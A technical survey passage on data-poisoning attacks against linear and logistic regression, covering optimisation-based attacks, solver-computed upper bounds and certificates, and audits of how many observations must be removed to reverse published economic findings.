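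The three-point example shows where such a gain can come from. Suppose the attacker can inject two points with coordinates between −4 and 4. Choosing the best single point, (4, −4), and then the best second point, (3.55, −4), gives a clean error of 22.01. But (4, −4) is the best choice only when the attacker injects a single point. If the attacker reoptimises the first point and then the second, both end up at about (3.53, −4) and the clean error rises to 22.10.

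### How much a better attack proves

Most of these results are now only of historical interest as scores. But when a new attack does more damage than an old one under the same rules, it proves that the old one was not optimal, so any defence tested only against the old attack was not tested against the worst case. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows that this can matter in practice, presenting three attacks that get past many common methods of filtering out anomalous training data.

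TRIM has a related weakness, because it needs an estimate of how much of the data is poison. Müller and colleagues point out that Jagielski and colleagues gave it the correct figure, which a real defender wouldn't know. In Müller and colleagues' tests, a low estimate left poison in the data and a high one removed unpoisoned records, and both increased the error. They therefore added a step that estimates the amount of poison from the data. With this step, the average error of ridge regression on warfarin doses was 8.51 under attack, almost the same as without poison, though this result also applies only to Flip.

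A series of improvements does not show how much more damage is possible. Gains can be small because the attacks are close to the worst case or because the searches all miss the same stronger attacks. In the example with one injected point, every small-step search that starts above the clean line with a positive feature ends at (1.5, 4). Different algorithms could all return its clean error of 1 to many decimal places and still miss more than 90% of the possible damage. The published searches also have much in common. For example, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues start from the same kind of flipped training records as Jagielski and colleagues, and they keep the batch attack's fixed responses.

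A simple upper bound limits how much damage the worst attack could do. In the tests of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, all responses lie between 0 and 1, so a regression that ignores the features and predicts ½ for every record has a squared error of at most ¼ on each. With 20% poison there are 300 honest and 60 injected records, so this regression has a total loss of at most 90. The trained model minimises total loss, so its total is also at most 90, and its mean squared error on the honest records is at most 90/300, or 0.30. The strongest attack on numerical features reached about 0.027, less than a tenth of this bound. The bound is probably much too high, but these experiments give no evidence of where between 0.027 and 0.30 the worst case lies.

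One could reply that an attack doesn't need to be optimal to demonstrate a vulnerability. If 2% poison makes a model predict the wrong dose for many more patients, the model is vulnerable, even if another attack would do more harm. Real attackers don't need the best attack, and may prefer one that requires little computation and little knowledge. Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021), in *The hammer and the nut*, question whether poisoning linear classifiers requires bilevel optimisation. In the settings they considered, a method that needed much less computation did at least as much damage as bilevel attacks.

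This reply is right about successful attacks, but a failed local search doesn't show that a model is robust. One defence can also look better than another merely because it makes the search harder. To rule this out, a defender needs an upper bound on the damage, like those that Costa and colleagues compute for logistic regression.

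## Global solvers: dual bounds and the gaps that remain

A global solver searches for the most damaging attack while computing a dual bound, so even a run that stops early reports the gap between the best attack found and the bound. Researchers have mostly tried such solvers on the setting that Şuvak and colleagues used for local search. In that setting, the attacker injects q records with responses fixed in advance and chooses their features within a box to make the error on clean data large.

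With the KKT condition in place of training, the coefficients must satisfy

Σ_i (x_i · β̂ − y_i)x_i + Σ_k (x_k · β̂ − y_k)x_k + λβ̂ = 0,

where i runs over the honest records and k over the injected ones. The first sum is linear in β̂. The second contains products of three variables, as in the one-feature case. Giving the error on an injected record its own variable, e_k = x_k · β̂ − y_k, reduces these to products of two. With m features, every injected record then contributes m products to the definition of e_k and another m to e_k x_k.

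An attack with 60 records and 35 numerical features, as in the largest house-price tests of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, has 4,200 of these products before counting categorical features. Lu, Fei and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* that leading solvers can have difficulty solving some quadratic problems with only tens of variables.

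### Relaxing one product

Suppose λ = 0 and the attacker adds one record to the three points. The record's response is fixed at −4, and its feature x can be anything from 0 to 4. The training condition is 9β̂ + xe = 9, where e = xβ̂ + 4. The best attack is x = 4, which lowers the slope to −0.28 and gives a clean error of 14.75.

A solver needs limits on both factors to relax the product xβ̂. A model that predicts zero everywhere has a total loss of 9 + 16 = 25 on the four records. Training minimises the total loss, so 9(β̂ − 1)² is at most 25 and the slope lies between −2/3 and 8/3. For the same reason, e is at most 5.

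The solver now replaces xβ̂ with a new variable w. Since x and β̂ + 2/3 are both nonnegative, so is their product, which gives w ≥ −(2/3)x. Pairing the other limits in the same way gives three more inequalities:

w ≥ 4β̂ + (8/3)x − 32/3,
w ≤ 4β̂ − (2/3)x + 8/3,
w ≤ (8/3)x.

These four inequalities are the McCormick envelope of the product, the smallest convex set that contains its graph over the intervals. In the middle, at x = 2 and β̂ = 1, the true product is 2, but the envelope allows anything from −1.33 to 5.33. When either variable is at an end of its interval, the envelope allows only the true value. Halving one of the intervals halves the width of the allowed range in the middle.

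Relaxing xe in the same way turns the search for the lowest slope into a linear program. Its optimum is a slope of −0.363, so no attack can cause a clean error above 16.7. The relaxation reaches this optimum at x = 2.45 and w = −0.42, although the product of x and the slope is 2.45 × (−0.363) = −0.89.

### Splitting the box

Spatial branch and bound reduces this error by splitting the range of x, as in the introductory example. If x is at most 2, the relaxed slope cannot fall below 1/13 and the clean error cannot exceed 7.7. The solver discards this half because x = 4 already achieves 14.75. In the other half, the upper bound falls from 16.7 to 15.9, and further splits lower it towards 14.75.

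A local search can supply the known attack, and *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) recommends starting it from the solution of the relaxation. Here a search that starts at x = 2.45 climbs straight to x = 4.

When the attacker also chooses categories, the solver needs a second kind of split. *Learning to Choose Branching Rules for Nonconvex MINLPs* (2026) distinguishes integer branching from spatial branching. Integer branching applies when an integer variable has a fractional value in the relaxation. Spatial branching deals with nonconvex constraints and usually splits continuous variables. The open-source solver SCIP can also add linear inequalities that cut off the current relaxed solution. According to *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (2023), SCIP branches if it finds no such cut, or if the cuts would remove little compared with the looseness of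 the envelopes. It splits between the variable's value in the relaxation and the middle of its interval.

The limits on the coefficients matter as much as the splitting. If we knew only that the slope in the example lay between −10 and 10, and derived the limits on e from that, the first relaxation would allow a slope of −7.29 and a clean error of 618. With no limits on the slope, the envelope would not restrict the product for x strictly between 0 and 4.

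Tighter limits can also make splitting unnecessary. We know from the first relaxation that the slope is at least −0.363. If we use this as the new lower limit and solve the relaxation again, the optimum is exactly −0.28, which proves that x = 4 is the best attack. Solvers often tighten limits this way before branching. Tightening works so well here because there is only one injected record and one feature.

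### Numerical and categorical features together

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues let the attacker choose categories as well as numbers. A house's neighbourhood, for example, becomes one column per neighbourhood, exactly one of which must equal 1. This makes the attacker's problem a mixed-integer bilevel problem with a ridge regression at the lower level. After the KKT substitution, a product of three variables can be made linear if two of them are binary, but not if only one is.

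The commercial solver Gurobi could find an optimal attack and prove it optimal only on instances with one injected record and at most two features of each type. With up to three injected records, it took a long time to improve its attacks, and its first attacks were no better than those from local optimisation of the numerical features. On data of the size used in earlier experiments, it never got past the first linear relaxation.

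Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore built a heuristic. Its first stage is their improved batch search over numerical features. The second stage goes through the injected records one at a time and builds two versions of each, one using the categories with the largest coefficients to push the prediction up and one using those with the smallest to push it down. It keeps the version with the larger prediction error if this improves the attack, and refits the regression. The heuristic then runs the numerical search again. Rounds after the first brought no improvement.

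With all features included, the complete heuristic raised the training error on house prices by 4.88% to 8.81% over the attack of Şuvak and colleagues, and the test error by 4.02% to 5.99%. On the health data, the gain in training error was at most 4.17%. With a small ridge penalty of 0.1, the average gain in training error on house prices ranged from 22% with 4% poison to 36% with 20%. The heuristic took less than twice as long as the earlier attack.

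Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how close their attacks are to the optimum, and leave upper bounds for full-size problems to future work.

### A coefficient bound that can fail

To give the solver finite limits, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds every coefficient by

σ/(σ² + λ) × (‖y‖ + √q + (Σy_i + q)/√(n + q)),

where y contains the n honest responses and σ is a singular value of the honest feature matrix. The theorem describes σ as the largest singular value, but the proof needs the smallest. Even with that correction, the bound does not always hold.

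The first factor comes from the matrix K^{-1}X^T, which turns responses into coefficients. Its singular values are σ_i/(σ_i² + λ), where σ_i are the singular values of X. Adding records can never lower the smallest σ_i. The proof uses this fact to claim that adding records cannot raise the largest value of σ_i/(σ_i² + λ) above its value at the smallest clean σ_i. This step is valid only if the smallest clean σ_i is at least √λ, because the expression rises with σ_i up to √λ, where it peaks at 1/(2√λ), and then falls. If the smallest clean σ_i is below √λ, an injected record can move it towards the peak.

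For the honest records (0, 0) and (0.01, 1) with λ = 1, the largest and smallest singular values are both 0.01 because there is only one feature. The theorem then bounds the slope's magnitude by 0.032 when one record is injected. Injecting (1, 1) and refitting with an intercept gives a slope of 0.20 with a summed loss. With an averaged loss, the slope is lower but still above this bound, at about 0.09 or more.

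Categorical features make small singular values likely. If each category has its own column, the columns for any one feature add up to a column of ones. With two such features, some nontrivial linear combination of the columns is zero, so the smallest singular value is also zero. Under the corrected theorem, every coefficient would then have to be zero.

The fix is to use 1/(2√λ) as the first factor whenever the smallest singular value is below √λ. If the model has an unpenalised intercept, the singular values should come from mean-centred features. When the responses lie between 0 and 1 and the regression minimises the average squared error plus λ‖β‖², this limits the absolute value of every coefficient to 1/(4√λ), for any number of records. The limit is 7.9 for λ = 0.001 and 0.079 for λ = 10.

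The theorem's range for the intercept has a separate problem because it assumes that the intercept equals the mean response, which is true only if the features average to zero. With honest records (0, 0) and (1, 1), an injected record (1, 1) and a negligible penalty, the intercept is 0, but the theorem places it between 1/3 and 2/3.

A limit that is too tight can produce a false certificate. Suppose we wrongly set a lower limit of −0.2 on the slope in the three-point example. The solver would discard x = 4, settle on x = 3.22, and report a clean error of 12.96 with a gap of zero, although the true worst case is 14.75. Retraining would confirm the effect of the attack at x = 3.22, but the dual bound would be wrong. Similarly, the heuristic attacks of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues are valid whether or not the theorem holds, but the optimality proofs for the toy problems depend on it, unless the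 limits happened to hold for those data.

### Logistic regression with one kind of nonconvexity

Costa and colleagues get much better dual bounds for logistic regression by rewriting the problem before giving it to the solver. The attacker again chooses only the features of the injected records, but now maximises the logistic loss on the honest ones. Because logistic regression predicts a probability, its training condition contains the sigmoid, a curved function of each prediction, as well as the products.

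For a record with features x and label 0 or 1, let θ be the log-odds that the model gives to the wrong label. The loss is φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), and its derivative is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). The reformulation replaces each sigmoid value in the training condition with a free variable α between 0 and 1, then uses Fenchel's inequality to force α back to the right value:

φ(θ) + φ*(α) − αθ ≥ 0, with φ*(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α).

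The left-hand side is called the Fenchel gap. It is zero only when α equals the sigmoid of θ. At θ = 0, for example, α = 0.5 gives a gap of zero and α = 0.9 gives a gap of 0.37.

The products αθ in these gaps would normally be nonconvex. But multiplying the training condition by β̂ shows that they sum to −2λ‖β̂‖² over all records. The sum of all the gaps is therefore

Σ[φ(θ) + φ*(α)] + 2λ‖β̂‖²,

which is convex. The reformulation requires this sum to be at most zero. No gap can be negative, so all of them must be zero, and a single convex constraint makes every α correct.

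Costa and colleagues then replace each product αx for an injected record with a vector h, which makes the training condition linear. Because the gaps are zero, they can also rewrite the loss on the honest records, which is convex in the coefficients, as a concave function of the new variables. The only nonconvex constraints left are the equations αθ = ±β̂ · h, one per injected record, with the sign given by the label.

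They tested the method on eight data sets, using 30% of each for training and adding 5% to 20% poison. They gave SCIP both the direct and the rewritten form of the problem, each with a basic and a tighter set of variable limits. SCIP did not prove an attack optimal in any of the 128 one-hour runs, even on the smallest problem, which had 64 clean records of forensic glass and three poisoned ones.

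These are the results with 5% poison for five of the data sets, using the tighter limits:

| Data | Best attack found | Ceiling, direct form | Ceiling, rewritten form | Gap, direct | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 45.55 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 227% | 62% |
| Forensic glass | 33.37 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 39% | 9% |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.8 | 43% | 18% |
| Stock index direction | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
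| Spam | 913.0 | 1004.4 | 967.4 | 10% | 6% |

Across all data sets and budgets, the gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% for the rewritten form and up to 227% for the direct form. Costa and colleagues derive the upper bounds for the direct form by comparing the trained model with one that gives every record a probability of one half, and SCIP never improved on these bounds within an hour. On the biopsy data, SCIP's own upper bound was 661.5.

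A small gap can have little to do with the solver. On the stock data, the clean model predicts barely better than a coin toss. A model that gives every record a probability of one half has a loss of about 260 on the honest records, and the best attack reaches 262. Adding the same loss per record for the injected points gives the ceiling of 273, so the gap was always going to be small.

With the tighter limits, SCIP found at least one attack in all 32 cases using the direct form, but in only 24 using the rewritten form. Attacks can be found quickly with a local solver, which took less than a second on average with five random starts for every data set except spam.

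Tighter limits on the variables barely improved the upper bounds for the rewritten form. They narrowed the coefficients' ranges to between 18% and 67% of their original width. But the nonconvex equations also involve the injected records' log-odds and α variables. The ranges of the log-odds stayed the same in 24 of the 32 cases, and the α variables could still take almost any value between 0 and 1. Costa and colleagues suggest strengthening the relaxations of the products in these equations. The method of Lu and colleagues could be a starting point. It rewrites a quadratic problem so that the solver's first McCormick relaxation is as tight as a semidefinite relaxation with the McCormick inequalities added, and it substantially sped up both Gurobi and SCIP on other quadratic problems.

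The reported upper bounds also have numerical weaknesses. *Spatial branch & bound solvers*, by Baltean-Lugojan, Ceccon and colleagues, distinguishes complete methods, which find the global optimum to within a tolerance if the arithmetic is exact, from rigorous methods, which do so even with rounding errors. Costa and colleagues compute the tighter limits with an ordinary numerical solver and widen them slightly for safety, but describe them as uncertified.

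They also keep every α between 10⁻⁸ and 1 − 10⁻⁸, because SCIP cannot evaluate logarithms of numbers too close to zero. This excludes any model that assigns a record log-odds beyond about ±18.4. For the biopsy data, their own limits allow log-odds of about ±28 on an injected record. Training may never produce such a model, but nobody has proved that, so the ceilings strictly apply to a slightly restricted problem.

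### What carries over to squared loss

Costa and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other models trained with a convex loss. For squared loss, the Fenchel constraint is unnecessary because the error is already linear in the prediction. Setting h_k = e_k x_k again makes the training condition linear. The remaining nonconvex equation for each injected record is

β̂ · h_k = e_k² + y_k e_k,

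which has m products and a square instead of 2m products. One complication is that e_k can be negative, whereas α is always positive. The box limits on h_k depend on the sign of e_k, so the solver needs an extra binary variable for each injected record whose sign is unknown.

The concave form of the objective carries over too, and it leads to a simple ceiling. Let r_k = x_k · β − y_k be the clean model's error on an injected record, and e_k the poisoned model's error on the same record. Subtracting the clean training condition from the poisoned one gives K(β̂ − β) = −Σe_k x_k. Multiplying both sides by β̂ − β then gives

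(β̂ − β)^T K(β̂ − β) = Σ e_k(r_k − e_k) ≤ ¼ Σ r_k²,

because e_k(r_k − e_k) is largest when e_k is half of r_k. For least squares, the left-hand side is exactly the rise in clean error. An injection attack can therefore raise the clean error by at most a quarter of the clean model's summed squared error on the injected records. With a ridge penalty, the same quantity limits the rise in the clean error plus λ times the squared length of the coefficients.

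In the three-point example, the clean model's error on (4, −4) is 8, so the ceiling is 64/4 = 16. This is lower than the 16.7 from the first McCormick relaxation, and it requires no limits on the slope. For (3, −3), the error is 6 and the ceiling is 9, which equals the clean error that this point causes. For a whole box, we only need the allowed record that the clean model predicts worst. With a fixed response, the clean model's error is linear in the features, so its absolute value is largest when each feature is at one end of its range.

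### Putting the box inside a ball

Another upper bound comes from enclosing the box in a ball and maximising the clean error over the ellipsoid of reachable coefficients, which follows from the single-point attack of Li and colleagues. If every feature and response lies between −½ and ½, the total energy of q records is at most q(m + 1)/4, plus q if the model has an intercept.

This upper bound gets looser as the number of features grows. With 35 features, the ball's radius is 3, so the attacker can move a single feature six times as far as the box allows. The bound also doesn't account for the responses being fixed.

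This rough comparison assumes 300 honest records and a regression without an intercept or penalty. The features are uncorrelated, and every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The regression has equal coefficients and explains half of the response's variance, so the clean mean squared error is 0.02. The last column gives the ceiling obtained by comparing the trained model with one that always predicts 0.

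| Features | Injected records | Ball around the box | Quarter of squared errors | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.094 | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| 35 | 12 | 0.146 | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| 35 | 60 | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.090 |

All three upper bounds are valid, so a defender can use the lowest. The first two are informative when there are few features and little poison. With 35 features, both are higher than the bound from comparison with a model that ignores the data, because the corners of the box are so far from any clean record. A solver's bound would then have to be below 0.05 or 0.09 to be useful.

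### Encoding the training run

These formulations all assume that training reaches its optimum. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues instead encode the alterations to the data, every step of gradient training and the final evaluation as constraints.

The distinction matters when training stops early. Suppose we train on the three points by gradient descent with an averaged loss and a step size of 0.1, starting from a slope of 0. The slope is 0.6 after one step, 0.84 after two and 0.936 after three, compared with 1 for least squares. If the attacker changes the third response from 2 to 5, least squares gives a slope of 5/3, but three steps give 1.56, and a certificate for the three-step run applies to that slope.

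Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer in every experiment, which is a linear regression or a linear classifier depending on the loss. Gurobi had an hour and eight processor threads for each problem. The data sets were small:

| Data | Training records | Features | Task | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Classification | Replace up to 8 records |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Regression | Change up to 50 responses by up to 0.5 |
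| Half-moons | 100 | 9 | Classification | Flip labels |

In the regression experiment, the attacker wanted to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The solver proved this attack optimal even though the attacker could alter almost a sixth of the records. This loss includes the model's error on the altered responses, so the result does not measure how much the attack harms predictions on clean data.

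This regression problem is easier than its size suggests, because the features are fixed. Each gradient step is linear in the responses and the current coefficients, so the final coefficients are linear in the responses, as in least squares. The summed training loss is a convex function of the changes, so some optimal attack moves each altered response by exactly 0.5 up or down. The solver still has to choose which responses to change and in which direction, with about 10^74 possibilities for 50 changes. But the problem doesn't contain the products of variable features and coefficients that kept Gurobi from solving the categorical ridge problem.

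When the attacker can replace whole records, those products reappear at every training step. In the basic formulation, any of the 80 Iris records can take any allowed value, so the limits are loose even for records the attacker leaves alone. Sosnin and colleagues therefore add eight free records and use binary variables to select which originals they replace. Only the free records then have loose limits.

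They also tighten the limits on the test predictions by solving two smaller optimisation problems for the whole test set instead of two for each test record. Both changes lowered the dual bound faster. To search for attacks, a heuristic swaps poisoned and clean records and retrains many models in parallel. This greatly reduced the time needed to prove optimality.

The classification objective also helps because it counts wrong predictions. If an attack causes seven errors, any proven upper bound below eight shows that it is optimal. With squared error, the solver has to close the gap almost completely to prove optimality.

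The solver proved optimality on the half-moons data for up to five label flips. With four or fewer flips, the heuristic can sometimes settle cases by trying every combination. Earlier methods that bound the effect of poisoning step by step guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all of these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small size of the data sets.

Each certificate applies to one random seed, with a fixed starting point and order of records. The attacker knows both, and a replaced record keeps its place in that order. If the defender shuffles the data differently, the worst attack may change and the solver has to start again. A certificate for the fully trained model would not have this limitation, because least squares and ridge regression with a positive penalty have a single solution that does not depend on the order of the records.

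## Removing data: audits of published regressions

An attacker who can delete records must choose which k of the n observations to remove. Statisticians study the same problem in published regressions without assuming an attacker. Surveys miss people, records get lost, and governments adopt policies that researchers tested somewhere else. If leaving out a handful of observations reverses a finding, a slightly different sample might have reversed it too. An audit looks for the smallest number of removals that changes a conclusion, usually the sign of one coefficient.

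Testing every subset is impractical even for small studies. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that rerunning a regression without each set of four observations from a sample of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per run.

### Why the worst points need not form the worst set

Removing one observation has an exact formula. If r_i = y_i − x_i · β is its residual in the full fit, the coefficients without it are

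β̂ = β − K^{-1}x_i r_i / (1 − h_i), with h_i = x_i^T K^{-1}x_i.

The number h_i is the observation's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are. An observation matters most if it has both a large residual and high leverage. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, extend the formula to a set S:

β̂ = β − (K − X_S^T X_S)^{-1} X_S^T r_S.

The products of features and residuals add up over the removed set, but the inverse is not additive because each removal also shrinks the matrix that the next one acts on.

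The least-squares slope of the three points used so far stays at 1 when points are removed, so the example here uses the four points (1,9), (2,6), (2,6) and (2,−5). Their slope, again without an intercept, is 23/13, or about 1.77.

| Removed | New slope |
|---|---|
| (1,9) | 1.17 |
| One copy of (2,6) | 1.22 |
| (1,9) and one copy of (2,6) | 0.25 |
| Both copies of (2,6) | −0.20 |

Removing (1,9) lowers the slope more than removing any other single point, but the pair whose removal lowers it most is the two copies of (2,6). Removing both copies cuts K from 13 to 5, so (2,−5) then counts for much more. A greedy search, which removes the most influential point, refits and repeats, starts with (1,9) and needs three removals to make the slope negative.

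For one feature, a better ranking solves the problem exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the fall in the slope as W/G, where W is the sum of x_i r_i over the removed points and G is the sum of x_i² over the points that remain. Removing a set of k points lowers the slope by more than η exactly when W − ηG is positive. The set that maximises W − ηG consists of the k points with the largest values of x_i r_i + ηx_i².

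With η = 0, the two highest-scoring points of the four are (1,9) and one copy of (2,6), and removing them lowers the slope by 1.52. With η = 1.52, (1,9) scores 8.75 and each copy of (2,6) scores 11, so the method picks the two copies, whose removal lowers the slope by 1.97. Another round with η = 1.97 picks the same pair, which proves that removing any other pair would not lower the slope more. The method goes back to Dinkelbach in 1967. It took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 removals from a million observations.

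The method may not be exact when the regression has an intercept or control variables. It first subtracts the parts of the feature and the response that these terms explain, then keeps these adjustments fixed as it removes data. A full refit would recompute the adjustments, which could change the worst set of points to remove.

### Approximate influence

Broderick and colleagues' method works for regressions with any number of features and for many other estimators. They give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls. For least squares, this amounts to dropping the factor 1 − h_i from the formula for removing one point. They add up the k largest effects, then rerun the regression without those k observations.

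The rerun matters because the approximation ignores how removing points shrinks the matrix. On the four points, it predicts that removing both copies of (2,6) lowers the slope by 0.76, but the true drop is 1.97. It even predicts that no removal can make the slope negative, since removing all three points that raise the slope would lower it by only 1.31. The method is meant for removing a small share of a large sample, where Broderick and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks with the share removed. A small influential set may still exist even if the method finds none.

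They re-examined several well-known economic experiments. In 2008 the state of Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The original study found that winners reported better health on seven measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Removing between 0.3% and 1.2% of the respondents reversed the sign of each effect. For the number of days on which poor health did not limit people's activities, removing 11 of about 22,000 respondents made the effect insignificant.

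The results of a Mexican cash-transfer programme were more mixed in their robustness. In the last period studied, reversing the programme's effect on the consumption of poor households, who received the money, required removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample. Reversing the effect on their ineligible neighbours required removing 30, or 0.7%, and removing three was enough to make it statistically insignificant. The original researchers had already excluded neighbours with very high consumption, so trimming outliers had not made that result robust.

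### The household in Mexico

One example comes from seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In the largest, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, removing a single household changes the sign of the estimated effect on business profits.

This is true, but the original estimate was too imprecise to establish the sign. It was a loss of $4.55 per two weeks with a standard error of $5.88, so the 95% interval ran from about −$16 to +$7. Without the household, the estimate is a gain of $0.40, well inside that interval. The effect on precision is at least as remarkable. Removing this one household lowers the standard error to $3.19, which cuts the estimated variance by about 70%.

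A stronger sign of fragility is that removing households can produce a significant result in either direction. Removing 14 households turns the result into a significant loss of $10.96, and removing 15 turns it into a significant gain of $7.03. These households are carefully chosen, and removing 15 at random would typically move the estimate by less than $0.20.

### Giving each observation a weight

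To bound the number of removals from below, the usual relaxation lets each observation have a weight w_i between 0 and 1, so that the auditor can remove a third of a household. The weighted regression satisfies

Σ w_i x_i (x_i · β − y_i) = 0,

which is one equation per coefficient. The auditor fixes the coefficient of interest at zero and maximises the total weight that remains.

If all the other coefficients are fixed too, these equations are linear in the weights and the task is a linear program. If the weights and the other coefficients are both free, the equations contain their products and are bilinear, like the equations for injected points. The four points have only one coefficient, so fixing it at zero leaves a linear program with the single equation

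9w₁ + 12w₂ + 12w₃ − 10w₄ = 0.

The best solution keeps (1,9) and (2,−5) whole, plus a twelfth of one copy of (2,6). It removes 1.92 points in total.

A fractional optimum of 1.92 proves that the auditor must remove at least two whole points to turn the coefficient from positive to negative. If removing a set of points changes the sign, then gradually reducing their weights to zero moves the coefficient continuously, and it reaches zero before the points are completely removed. The fractional optimum therefore never exceeds the number of whole removals needed, and since that number is an integer, the auditor can round up. Here two removals are enough, so the minimum is exactly two.

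The reverse inference does not automatically hold, because setting every partial weight to zero disturbs the equations. The auditor has to refit the regression to see whether the sign changes. A fractional solution gives no lower bound unless it has been proved optimal.

### Removable sets and proved minimums

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, were the first to compute useful upper and lower bounds. They get the upper bound by finding a removable set, trying many values of the free coefficients and solving the linear program for each. They get the lower bound by dividing the space of free coefficients into regions in which no residual changes sign. Within a region, the equations become linear if the variables are the products of each weight and its residual, rather than the weights themselves. The total weight is then nonlinear, but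 a linear function approximates it well in a small enough region.

They prove that a version of this method estimates the fractional optimum to within a small share of n, provided few observations lie very close to any one fitted plane. Its running time grows roughly like n^d for d coefficients. They also show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the exponent for any exact algorithm must grow in proportion to d. The versions they ran lack the accuracy guarantee but still give valid bounds for any data.

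The main test used house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. It regressed prices on each ordered pair of features and bounded the smallest number of tracts whose removal would cancel the first feature's effect. The upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two in 116 of 156 regressions. Removing ten tracts was enough to cancel some effects, but cancelling others required removing more than half.

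One regression related prices to the share of land zoned for large lots, controlling for crime. The greedy search removed 90% of the tracts before the effect vanished. Moitra and Rohatgi needed to remove only 27%, and proved that at least 8% was necessary. The 27% were the tracts that had any such zoning, all with low crime rates. Their influence came from the group as a whole, which the greedy search did not detect because it removes one tract at a time. In one regression with three features, the method proved that at least 23 tracts had to be removed, while the smallest sufficient sets found had 38 to 40. It could not handle larger regressions.

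Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, used Gurobi to solve the weighted problem, both with fractional weights and with weights of 0 or 1. Restricting the weights to 0 or 1 gives an exact mixed-integer formulation, which Gurobi solves by branch and bound given enough time. Gurobi did better with fractional weights. Rounding the fractional solution and refitting always gave a valid removable set in their tests. On the Boston regressions, the gap between the bounds was below 1% in more than 90% of cases.

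For trials that compare a treated group with a control group, they found an exact method that needs no solver. The slope is then the difference between the two group means. To lower it with k removals, the auditor should remove the highest responses among the treated and the lowest among the controls. Only the split between the groups is unknown, so one can try every split. This takes almost no time and settles all seven microcredit trials:

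| Trial | Households | Removals found by approximate influence | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16,560 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 6,863 | 6 | 6 |
| Philippines | 1,113 | 9 | 9 |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 11 | 11 |
| Bosnia | 1,195 | 14 | 13 |
| Mongolia | 961 | 16 | 15 |

The approximation was off by at most one household here. For Morocco, Moitra and Rohatgi's fractional lower bound of 10.4 proves that at least 11 removals are necessary. For Mexico, their method gave a removable set of 356 but no useful lower bound.

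The exact method also applies to studies that compare changes over time in two groups. In a classic study of minimum wages and fast-food employment, the answer was to remove 10 of 384 pairs of before-and-after records. After half an hour, Gurobi had only narrowed the number to between 6 and 10. On the Mexican trial, Gurobi reported a wrong solution to the fractional problem as optimal until Freund and Hopkins added a constraint.

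Larger regressions exposed a mistake in how researchers had used the approximation. A study of voting rights and the imprisonment of Black Americans in the South reported that reversing its result required removing at least 19% of the data. But the software had only found a set of that size that was enough to reverse the result, which did not rule out a smaller one. Freund and Hopkins found a set of 28 observations out of 504, less than 6%. They had no lower bound for this study, so the true minimum may be smaller.

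Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, obtain lower bounds for regressions with many features by splitting the exact formula for the effect of removing a set of observations into the sum of the influence approximations, which sorting maximises exactly, and a correction for the shrinking matrix. They bound the correction by a product of three factors and take the worst case of each separately, even if the worst cases involve different observations.

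The four points show why such a crude step can be enough. If the auditor removes one point, its x_i r_i is at most 7.23, reached by removing (1,9), and the sum of x_i² over the remaining points is at least 9, reached by removing a point with feature 2. No single removal reaches both bounds, but together they limit the fall in the slope to at most 7.23/9 ≈ 0.80. The slope therefore stays positive, and at least two removals are necessary.

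The first algorithm, ACRE, fails when the regression has a column for each category, such as each country, because removing every observation in a small category makes the matrix singular and the bound infinite. The second algorithm, OHARE, first subtracts the category averages and tracks how removals change them. It then uses dynamic programming to combine the bounds over all ways of dividing the k removals among the categories.

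Both algorithms give valid bounds for any data set. Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove that the upper and lower bounds on the change in a coefficient nearly meet in large samples, if the data follow a linear model with normal errors and the features don't have very heavy tails. For ACRE, this holds for up to roughly n/√d or n²/d² removals, whichever is smaller. ACRE can handle only about 30,000 observations, because it stores several n × n matrices in memory.

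These are some of the results for reversing a sign:

| Study | Observations | Coefficients | Smallest set found | Proved minimum | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, last period | 4,191 | 18 | 26 | 20 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Cash transfers, poor households, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
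| Medicaid, self-rated health | 23,361 | 18 | 257 | 77 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Medicaid, days without limited activity | 21,881 | 18 | 72 | 21 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Political freedom and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Voting rights and imprisonment | 504 | 48 | 28 | None | Freund and Hopkins |

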